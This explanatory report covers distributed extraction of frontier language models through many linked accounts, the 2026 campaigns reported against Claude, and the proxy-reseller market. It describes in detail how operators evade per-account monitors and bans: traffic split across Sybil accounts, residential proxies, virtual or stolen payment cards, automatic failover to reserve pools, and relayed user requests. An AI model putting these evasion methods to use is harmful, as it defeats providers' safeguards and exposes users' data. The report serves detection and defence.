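# Model extraction spread across many accounts, and how providers link the accounts

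## What a distributed extraction campaign is and why per-account limits miss it

A large language model is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language or code. The companies that train the most capable ones, called frontier models, mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access. People type requests into a chat page, while software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). One request and its answer are called an exchange. An API customer opens an account, which holds the billing details and the record of use. The provider issues a key, a secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request so that the provider knows which account to charge.

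A model's answers can also be used to train another model, which then picks up some of its abilities. This is called distillation. AI companies do it openly with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes illicit when somebody does it covertly against the provider's terms. US security agencies made the same distinction in a September 2026 advisory. They called the technique itself legitimate but objected to coordinated extraction, the misuse of accounts and efforts to get round providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. An extraction campaign is an organised effort to collect a model's answers in bulk to copy its abilities. A distributed campaign spreads the collection over many accounts.

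The motive for these campaigns is cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes competitors acquiring abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at far lower cost. Neither source is neutral, since Anthropic sells the model in question and the White House was making a case against a rival.

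A small experiment in Khilar (2026), *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, suggests why a copier wants many answers. Khilar trained a tiny model that could solve only 3.5% of the school mathematics problems it was tested on. It gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. A different model, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 pairs and nothing further from 900, because it only had to learn the format of the answers. The pairs came from existing datasets and chat logs, with no live teacher model, and these numbers will not carry over to frontier models. But it is probably still true that teaching a model a new skill takes many answers, while a few are enough to bring out a skill it already has.

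### Watching one account at a time

A per-account monitor looks for bulk collectors by judging each account only on its own activity. The simplest monitors limit request volume. Subtler ones examine how an account's requests relate to one another. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) introduced an early monitor of this kind.

PRADA protected two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. It was meant to catch attackers who had few real pictures and made more by slightly altering the ones they had, often by a fixed amount. For each new picture from a client, PRADA computes the distance to the most similar earlier picture from the same client that the classifier put in the same class. In ordinary use, these distances follow something close to a bell curve. An attacker's altered pictures are a controlled distance from the originals,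 so the distances cluster at a few values. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards outliers and runs a Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for bell-curve shape that yields a number between 0 and 1. If the result is below a chosen threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

PRADA worked well on the digit classifier. With the threshold at 0.96, it raised no false alarms and flagged two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. It flagged a third after 5,560 queries, the first 5,000 of which were random images. It worked less well on traffic signs. A threshold low enough to avoid false alarms missed one attack entirely, and raising it enough to catch that attack caused many false alarms for an honest client, a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it drove closer.

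Juuti and colleagues also estimated how many extra queries an attacker would need to hide. Padding the stream with useless queries until the distances looked normal took at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself. Splitting the attack among several clients takes far fewer, and the researchers concede that with enough clients it defeats PRADA. PRADA calculates distances only within each client's queries, so it never compares a manufactured picture with its parent if different clients sent them. It also never tests a client that stops at 100 queries, so an attack of 1,600 queries divided evenly among 16 clients would go entirely unexamined.

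The same thing happens with language models. Khilar planted a simulated campaign in real chat traffic. Its 50 accounts sent about 1,640 mathematics questions a week, or roughly 33 each, which matched the volume of typical users. Per-account tests caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks, while a test that compared accounts with each other caught it in 79–93% of weeks, depending on the run. The higher rate overstates how well the comparison would work in practice, because the campaign made up at least 14% of the monitored accounts, far more than it would at a real provider. Anthropic gives an example of what a per-account monitor misses. A prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning is unremarkable from one account, but Anthropic saw variations on such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

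### One party, many accounts

Accounts that look independent but have a single controller are Sybil accounts. The term dates from 2002, when Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed the problem for peer-to-peer systems, which are networks of computers with no central server. Such a network might store a file on several machines so that one dishonest machine can do little harm. The protection disappears if the several machines are really one machine using several names. (The name, which a colleague of Douceur's suggested, comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman with a diagnosis of dissociative identity disorder.)

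Douceur distinguishes entities, the real parties, from identities, the names they present, and asks how a participant could tell whether two identities belong to two entities. Without a trusted authority to vouch for anyone, the participant can only set a test that consumes resources, such as a computational puzzle with a time limit. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so a party with ρ times that machine's resources can pass as ρ identities. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or one party could solve puzzles one after another under an unlimited number of names. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers also fails, because if q vouchers are enough for admission, a party with q accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under assumptions about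 equal resources and coordination that no large system meets. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either proposed certification by a trusted party, as Douceur had, or offered no solution.

A model provider is better placed than the peers Douceur described because it is a central authority. It issues every account and could in principle require a passport for each. If it accepts something lighter, such as an e-mail address or a payment card, it relies on the issuer's rules about how many one person may hold. Douceur warned about this kind of reliance. One storage system of the time, for example, identified machines partly by their network addresses, so it depended on the body that allocated addresses, whose rules could change for unrelated reasons.

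The reasoning about resource tests also applies to money. If each account costs c to obtain, a party with a budget B can hold B/c of them. A check made only once, at sign-up, has the same weakness as puzzles set one after another, because the same person may be able to pass it again later under a different name.

### What a stricter limit buys

If an operator needs Q exchanges a day and an account draws attention once it sends more than T a day, the operator needs about Q/T accounts. One 2026 campaign peaked at close to 3,000,000 exchanges a day, according to Anthropic figures reported by WDEZ, a US radio station. At that volume, the operator would need about 3,000 accounts if T is 1,000, and about 6,000 if T is 500.

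A lower limit does raise the operator's costs. If each account makes T exchanges a day, the provider bans a share b of the pool every day, and each replacement costs c, then replacements add bc/T to the cost of each exchange. With invented but not absurd values of 10% for b and $5 for c, halving the limit raises this surcharge from 0.05 to 0.1 cents per exchange, and the operator carries on. Anthropic says that when it bans one account, another takes its place. Doubling the cost of an account would raise the surcharge as much as halving the limit, but every honest newcomer would bear some of that cost too.

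A stricter limit also flags more honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts, of which 2,000 send more than 1,000 requests a day and 5,000 send more than 500 (these numbers are also invented). Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 500 brings another 3,000 honest customers under suspicion. Meanwhile, the campaign's operators have divided their traffic among more accounts, so none of the accounts above the new limit are theirs.

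This is a practical concern because real usage is so uneven. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, examined three separate hours of traffic from Chutes, a public platform that runs language models. The ten largest accounts sent 77–87% of the requests in each hour. In two of those hours, close to three in ten active accounts sent between 31 and 2,000 requests, and an account that sends 42 an hour around the clock reaches 1,000 a day. Chutes is an open platform and some of its heavy accounts may be campaigns, so the proportions at a frontier provider could be quite different. Still, heavy use alone is clearly weak evidence of extraction.

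Wrongful bans happen. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. Those totals cover every kind of violation, so we can't calculate an error rate for distillation bans from them. The reversals also leave out honest users who never appealed.

### From accounts to operators

A limit of 1,000 exchanges per *operator* would expose the campaign, because its 3,000,000 exchanges a day would exceed it. But the provider's logs record accounts, not operators, so the provider has to infer which accounts share an operator. This task is called the linking problem. A linking signal is any observation that makes it more likely that accounts share an operator, such as a common payment card or closely coordinated activity. A false link is a connection drawn between accounts that do not share an operator.

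"Catching a campaign" conflates three questions that need different evidence: whether the accounts are connected, whether the group is extracting a model, and who runs the group.

A link between accounts is, on its own, weak evidence of an extraction campaign, because a company may legitimately spread one queue of work over several keys. Khilar included a simulated company of this kind in tests of a detector based on request timing, and the detector flagged it just as it flagged campaigns. Timing can show that accounts share machinery, but other evidence is needed to show what the machinery is for.

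Whether a group of accounts is extracting a model depends largely on what it asks, but innocent groups can look suspicious by this measure too. When Khilar simulated customers using 3 or 10 accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems, the query monitor raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. Unconnected accounts can also send similar questions, as when hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline. Khilar calls all such similarity among ordinary accounts benign coordination. The provider's logs also don't show whether somebody trains a competing model on the answers, which would settle the matter.

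The party that controls the accounts may be a reseller, and the AI developer extracting the model may be only one of its many customers. Anthropic reports a proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A provider could therefore correctly link the accounts and identify some of their traffic as extraction, but still accuse the wrong company.

### Reading a detector's scores

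Most of the evidence on linking accounts is reported as a few accuracy measures, which one example can illustrate. A provider is reviewing ten accounts, four of which belong to a campaign. A detector ranks the ten from most to least suspicious and places the campaign accounts 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th. The provider flags the top three.

| Measure | What it asks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of the flagged accounts are in the campaign? | 2 of 3, or 67% |
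| Recall | What share of the campaign did the provider flag? | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| False-alarm rate | What share of the unrelated accounts did it flag? | 1 of 6, or 17% |
| AUC | How often does a random campaign account rank above a random unrelated one? | 20 of 24 pairs, or 0.83 |

An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector that looks good in a small test can still be useless on a large platform. If the number of unrelated accounts grows from six to 6,000, with the same spread of scores and the same cut-off score, then recall, the false-alarm rate and AUC stay the same. But the provider now flags 1,000 innocent accounts along with the two guilty ones, and precision drops to 0.2%.

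A monitor can also do well on one measure and poorly on another on the same data. When the query monitor in Khilar's experiments raised a correct alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. Those accounts are a good seed, meaning a few known members from which to look for the rest, but a poor ban list because most of the campaign is missing from it. A later version ranked weeks containing a deliberately inconspicuous campaign above ordinary weeks with an AUC of 0.97, but at the threshold needed to keep false alarms rare, it caught that campaign in only 4% of weeks.

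The unit of a false-alarm rate also matters. Khilar's rate is per week, while the rate Juuti and colleagues report for PRADA is per block of 50 queries. At their strictest traffic-sign setting, PRADA's rate was 0.1%, excluding the simulated car. A client who sends 6,000 queries goes through 120 blocks, so that rate produces about one false alarm for every eight such clients.

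## How the campaigns reported in 2026 divided their traffic

Most public information about the size of extraction campaigns comes from a few disclosures in 2026, nearly all by Anthropic, which sells the Claude models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In a September threat report, Anthropic gave figures for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and the electronics maker Xiaomi. The only campaign reported by another provider targeted Google's Gemini model. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026)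 describes that campaign but does not name an operator.

The table lists the operators to which these sources attributed the campaigns. The last column divides exchanges by accounts and by days where both figures cover the same period.

| Operator as attributed | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given | – | Anthropic, February |
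| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | – | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given | – | Anthropic, February |
| Unnamed | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | – | Google Threat Intelligence Group, February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 | Freifeld, June |
| Alibaba, busiest day | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | Anthropic, September |
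| Alibaba, total | May to July | Over 151 million | No total | – | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot, customers' requests | Ten days, undated | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot, total | May to July | Over 23 million | No total | – | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | – | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | Ten days in June | About 770,000 | 273 | About 280 | Anthropic, September |
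| Zhipu, total | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | No total | – | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 | Anthropic, September |

These rates are averages, calculated as if every account had been open for the whole period. Many opened late or closed early, so the rates for longer periods are probably too low.

### Heavily used accounts and lightly used ones

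Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 exchanges each on the campaign's busiest day, while Moonshot's averaged about six. A limit of 500 exchanges a day would catch a typical Alibaba account but not a typical Moonshot one.

Even 860 requests a day, or 36 an hour around the clock, is well within the range of the busier Chutes accounts that Khilar examined. Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and other long, multi-step tasks. Software that does such work usually sends the model a new request after each step, so an honest programmer could also reach several hundred a day.

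Moonshot's rate of six requests a day per account looks like casual use, but Alibaba could not have matched it at its volume. Sending 3 million exchanges a day at that rate would have taken more than 500,000 accounts, over 20 times the number in the June letter. An operator who wants that many answers has to send more requests from each account.

The figure for Moonshot counts only the customer requests that Moonshot passed on to Claude. Moonshot sent them through a proxy service, a business that resells access to a model through a pool of accounts. If the service had other customers, the same accounts were busier than six requests a day suggests. These requests were probably also a small part of Moonshot's activity, at about 30,000 a day compared with an average total of about 250,000 a day for May to July. Anthropic does not say how Moonshot spread the rest.

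Moonshot had also divided its traffic very differently in an earlier campaign. According to the February figures, it collected 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 per account over an unstated period. So a provider that learns the pattern of one company's campaign may not recognise the same company's next one.

Zhipu's rate per account also depends on which exchanges are counted. If its 273 accounts carried only the reasoning extraction, each averaged about 280 exchanges a day. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days. If the 273 accounts carried all of them, each averaged about 1,100 a day, more than Alibaba's accounts averaged on their busiest day.

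### Why the Alibaba account counts differ

The June letter put Alibaba's accounts at almost 25,000. The September report gives over 3,500 on the busiest day and nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools. Anthropic does not reconcile these figures, but they measure different things. The letter's total covers 45 days, so it includes accounts that Anthropic banned during that period and their replacements.

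The two account figures can both be correct. If about 3,500 accounts were active at any time and 25,000 were used over 45 days, the average account lasted a little over six days. This is only a rough illustration, because the busiest day may have come after the period the letter covers, and the usual number of active accounts may have been lower.

The exchange totals are harder to reconcile. The letter's 28.8 million exchanges average 640,000 a day. Even if all of them fell in May and early June, at least 122 million of the September total remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's operators more than tripled their pace after the period in the letter, or Anthropic later attributed earlier traffic to them that it had missed in June, or both.

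### How the operators spread their requests

Load balancing spreads work across several machines so that none is overloaded. An extraction campaign can spread requests across accounts in the same way, using client code called a dispatcher to choose which account's key carries each request. Anthropic inferred load balancing in DeepSeek's February campaign from synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It suggested that DeepSeek wanted higher throughput and better reliability as well as concealment. An honest company with several keys also wants throughput and reliability.

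Central control also lets an operator redirect many accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Abuse other than model extraction also uses rotating accounts. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used many throwaway accounts to run fake dating profiles on Claude and defraud lonely people. The studio sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, roughly eight times Xiaomi's daily volume.

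Alibaba also had accounts in reserve. Its first pool used disposable e-mail addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes software that makes such a switch automatically when a provider blocks a route. A provider can therefore ban every account it knows about and barely slow the campaign. Anthropic does not say how much traffic Alibaba lost in the switch.

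The reserve of accounts may not have belonged to Alibaba alone. Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which it takes as a sign that different companies often use the same proxy networks. Anyone who assumed that a single operator was behind all the accounts would have wrongly attributed those requests to Alibaba.

Some operators mix different kinds of account. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot's accounts reached Claude in several ways, and that this made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers used the providers' own APIs, cloud companies that offer the same models, and aggregators, which offer many models in one place and automatically obscure information about who is asking. The developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their teams,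 which put many people on one account.

Mixing access routes probably helps campaigns because each route leaves different records and has a different pattern of normal use. Heavy use of an API account looks very different from heavy use of a personal subscription, and a cloud company may hold billing details that the model's developer never sees. Anthropic found that campaigns most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened the checks on all three.

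### Requests from real users

The hardest traffic to recognise comes from relays, which forward the requests of real, independent users to the model. In Anthropic's account, customers sent requests to Kimi, Moonshot's own model, and Moonshot silently forwarded them to Claude. The customers saw Claude's answers and believed they came from Kimi, while Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek was more selective, searching incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, tagging the customers who used them and forwarding some of those customers' requests to Claude.

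Relayed requests vary with the people who write them. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company used Kimi to build an internal system and exposed private code and working login credentials from several major companies. The engineer had no way of knowing that the requests were going to Claude. A monitor looking for extraction prompts would find only a programmer's real work in them.

Xiaomi also used real requests, but first answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Most of the replaying began just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending. Real people had written the requests, but Xiaomi chose when to send them to Claude, so their timing did not have to follow anyone's working day.

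Proxy services can also hide a campaign's requests among those of real users. Anthropic reported in February that one service that did this ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

An AI developer can collect answers without controlling any accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company to harvest its customers' exchanges. Its evidence that this was the purpose is circumstantial. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and does not disclose its connection to MiniMax. In cases like these, the traffic on the accounts may consist only of customers' own work, because the copying happens after the answers leave the provider.

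### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) a day later. In September, the US agencies named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and none of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

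Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) included the ministry's position in its coverage of Anthropic's September report, but the ministry was answering the US agencies and had spoken on 9 September, the day before that report came out.

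Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". He pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, so his point does little to answer the charge that companies used fake identities and stolen payment cards. The ministry's general denial covers that charge but includes no detail that an outsider could check.

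### What the totals mean

Some people outside China also have doubts, mainly about how much the collected answers matter. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are uneven. A developer without a full training process for some skill can gain a great deal from a quick round of distillation. But the article describes most distillation as fairly benign work that uses a lot of model output to refine existing data into a small amount of good training material.

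Zhipu made 3 million exchanges in ten days but used most of them to clean material it had already collected, so the total is a poor measure of how many new training examples it got. Anthropic counters that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the September report gives no numbers for this.

Campaigns often tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in an Anthropic test, a model trained on full traces scored 80.4% on a set of programming problems, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Two campaigns with the same number of exchanges could therefore differ considerably in value to the companies behind them.

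The table also leaves out most of the industry. The US agencies say that Chinese companies targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, and deliberately spread their work over several providers. Anthropic's figures would include only part of the activity of a company that did so. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that figures from different observation periods do not measure how common distillation is in China as a whole.

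Government statements offer some support for Anthropic's report, but they may not be independent of it. In an April memo quoted by Lawfare, the White House referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Two months earlier, Anthropic had published its count of 24,000 accounts and said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities.

These figures cover only detected campaigns. A campaign that sent six varied requests a day from each account, with no shared payment details, would be among the hardest to detect. Better detection may also explain some of the apparent growth. At July's average of about 860,000 exchanges a day, DeepSeek's traffic would have matched its entire February total in just over four hours. Without dates for the February campaign, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether DeepSeek expanded enormously or Anthropic became better at finding its traffic.

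Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new defences have since cut the data campaigns harvest by around 90 to 99%. EconoTimes describes a matching fall in extracted reasoning tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). Both falls are in what operators obtained, and operators may still be sending as many requests from as many accounts as before.

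许 reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. At the average rate per account on Alibaba's busiest day, an account that lasts two hours sends about 70 exchanges. If every account lasted only that long, an operator would need about 42,000 new ones a day to sustain 3 million exchanges a day.

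## Proxy services, resellers and routers between the operator and the provider

An operator can buy access to accounts that other people already control instead of creating thousands of its own. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses generally reached Claude through proxy services, which Chinese users call transfer stations.

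These businesses serve many people besides AI developers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but people there get it through proxy services, and Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that these users include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. An occupant of one Beijing office building, quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, said that six of its roughly 30 tenants are in this business.

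The size of the market is uncertain. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a different number, "over 10,800", in its summary. One business can run several servers, so neither number shows how many proxy services there are.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to fix a bug. The programmer pays a proxy service in yuan, through WeChat or Alipay, and sets the coding software to contact the service's server instead of Anthropic's. That server runs a gateway, a program that gives many users access to a model through one address. The gateway checks the programmer's balance and forwards the request with an API key from its pool. Anthropic's system charges the account that the key belongs to, runs the model and returns the answer to the gateway, which passes it on and deducts the cost from the programmer's balance. The programmer's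 next request may use a different key.

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found that almost every proxy service it examined used one of two open-source gateways. Honest companies use the same two programs to put their own accounts behind one address and track each team's spending. A provider that recognises the gateway therefore learns very little about whether anyone is reselling access.

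The programmer receives an answer but can't check which account, or even which model, produced it. The proxy service sees the programmer's payment, the prompt, the answer and the key. Anthropic also sees the prompt and the answer, but its sign-up and payment records describe whoever created the account, and the network address belongs to the proxy service. For example, most of the 5,380 accounts that carried Moonshot's customer requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

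The text of a request usually reaches the provider intact, so the provider may know who wrote a prompt even when it doesn't know who sent it. According to Anthropic, the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed to Claude included names, e-mail addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages.

Customers can't check which model a proxy service is using, and some services exploit this by substituting another. Qian cites an audit of 17 services in which researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, found that such swaps were widespread. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the official version scored almost 84%. Swapping is a serious problem for anyone buying training data, because a weaker model's answers are worth less. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI describes Chinese developers' quality checks as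 a way to detect providers' countermeasures, but the same checks would probably also detect a reseller's substitution.

### Who supplies the accounts

The market has several layers. At the top, account merchants register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones, while other merchants sell foreign phone numbers and virtual payment cards that pass US and European billing checks. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts, manage their usage limits, switch to other accounts when a provider flags one, and offer the whole pool through a single connection. Proxy services sell that connection at retail, with invoices and customer-support chat groups. Their customers include programmers, companies, AI developers, and smaller resellers who repackage the access for individuals on Taobao.

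Lenhard notes that many businesses run both a pool and a proxy service. But according to Qian, almost nobody covers the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly. When a provider bans one proxy service's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

This division of labour complicates linking because each layer leaves its own traces. If one merchant opened 500 accounts with similar e-mail addresses and sold 100 to each of five pools, the sign-up records would connect all 500, although five different businesses now run them. Shared servers would connect the accounts within each pool, and similar prompts would connect the accounts that carried a particular buyer's requests. A provider that treated all these links as the same kind of evidence could put the accounts of many unrelated people into one enormous group.

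### How resellers undercut the official price

Qian gives the usual price as 1 yuan for usage that would officially cost $1. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, found a seller on Telegram asking six cents. The ten cheapest services that Lenhard tracks had median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%, which means they charged roughly two to six cents. One package offered $3,333 of Claude usage for 425 yuan. (Lenhard converts this to $0.13 per dollar of usage, but the division gives 0.13 *yuan*, or about two cents.)

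The real discounts are probably smaller than these advertised prices suggest, because a customer may pay for an expensive model and get a cheap one, and some services may inflate the number of tokens they charge for. Still, a reseller who paid the official price could not charge these prices for long without another source of income, so much of the supply must cost resellers far less.

One source of resold access is the free credit on new API accounts, which is $5 according to Qian. Resellers register accounts in bulk to collect it. At six cents on the dollar, $5 of usage sells for 30 cents, so this is profitable only if an account costs less than that to create. Even a small increase in the cost of signing up could make it unprofitable.

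Other companies' products can also provide free access. Amazon's programming tool Kiro has a free tier that includes Claude. Dekker found sellers on Telegram offering these accounts at a fraction of Anthropic's rate and openly marketing them as suitable for distillation. Customer-support chatbots are another target, and a company that puts one on its website without strict limits may end up paying to answer requests from a proxy service's customers.

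Resellers can also offer low prices by dividing subscriptions among several customers, each with an hourly allowance. A heavy user of a $200 monthly Claude plan can get far more than $200 worth of usage at API prices. If a fully used plan provided $2,000 worth (an invented figure), the reseller would pay 10 cents for each dollar of usage. The provider presumably sets its flat price expecting most subscribers to use much less.

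Resellers also exploit corporate and educational discounts, which probably helps explain why Anthropic found so many fraudulent accounts in its education, security research and start-up programmes. These programmes are hard to police because students and new companies have little history to check, and demanding more proof would turn away some of the people the provider wants to help.

Stolen payment cards and keys are the cheapest source of access, because somebody else pays. Lenhard describes abusers who use stolen cards and others who pay normally, then dispute the charge after using the service. With a stolen key, the bill goes to the key's rightful owner. Anthropic describes extortionists who stole a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks. They were breaking into other organisations and showed no sign of distillation, but a proxy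 service could just as easily add such a key to its pool. The account would then have a real owner with an honest payment history, and banning it as part of a campaign would punish the victim of a theft.

Qian says it is difficult to verify how much of the supply is stolen, and suspects that the trade in stolen cards shares some people and infrastructure with the milder methods.

### When one pool serves many buyers

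Because proxy services can put many customers behind one account, a provider cannot safely treat a group of linked accounts, or even a single account, as one operator. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had spent about an hour on the grant application. Assuming that the account had one user would have meant attributing the virus research to all the other customers as well.

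In a large pool, such as the mixed network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February, extraction can reach almost every account. In an invented example, suppose that 10% of such a pool's requests are extraction, each account carries 100 requests a day, and the dispatcher chooses accounts at random. The chance that an account carries no extraction on a given day is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000, so on a typical day virtually all 20,000 accounts would carry some. Even if extraction were only 1% of requests, about 63% of the accounts would carry some each day.

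Per-account precision and recall are then of little use, because there is no separate set of campaign accounts to find. The provider might reasonably ban the whole pool for unauthorised resale, but to work out how much extraction took place and for whom, it has to sort individual requests.

Choosing accounts at random is expensive for customers, though. Coding software resends much of the earlier conversation with each request, and providers charge very little for text they have recently processed for the same account. Qian points out that customers of a service that rotates accounts frequently lose this saving and pay full price for the repeated text. A service therefore has a reason to leave each conversation on one account if it is trying to limit customers' bills. This would give the provider longer runs of related requests to examine and a better chance of telling buyers apart.

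Several AI developers can also be customers of the same pool, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi apparently were. Developers whose requests come through the same accounts may share only a supplier, and may not know about each other. Anthropic gives separate totals for the three companies but does not explain how it divided the traffic on shared accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of any total might be someone else's.

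### Buying answers that other people asked for

A proxy service can save every exchange that passes through it. The records are valuable because they contain real tasks, often with several rounds of correction and a final answer that a person has checked. Qian reports that, according to several Chinese developers, cheap access is just a way to attract customers, and the real profit comes from the logs. This would help explain prices that seem too low even for a business with free or stolen accounts.

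There is still little evidence of a large trade in logs. Qian describes it as unverified whether proxy services systematically collect and sell them, and who buys them. Datasets of Claude's reasoning circulate publicly, but their origin is unclear. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who described distillation as an industry worth billions of yuan but refused to name any companies.

Anthropic names a buyer, SenseTime, which did not have to send Claude any extraction prompts to get the transcripts it bought. SenseTime still appeared in Anthropic's records because it used Claude to write the software for its distillation process and to launch and monitor training runs. Such requests may look much like other machine-learning engineering, but they can reveal what a company is doing with the data it has bought. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases from these requests, though it does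 not say so.

A developer can also collect logs by becoming a reseller, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing through its shell company. Anthropic infers this purpose partly from the service's lack of Chinese models, even MiniMax's own. The inference is plausible but not very strong, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so a reseller interested only in profit might also sell only American models. Anthropic has not published proof that MiniMax trained on the saved exchanges, which would be much more convincing.

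If the accusation is correct, MiniMax controls the accounts and wants the answers, but its paying customers write the questions. The provider could link the accounts and still find no prompts written to extract the model.

### Routers and automatic failover

Some intermediaries are legitimate, including aggregators such as OpenRouter that work under agreements with the model providers. A provider sees each aggregator as one very large customer. Aggregators obscure who is sending each request. The NSA, CISA and FBI treat this as a means of avoiding detection, but it can also protect an honest customer's privacy.

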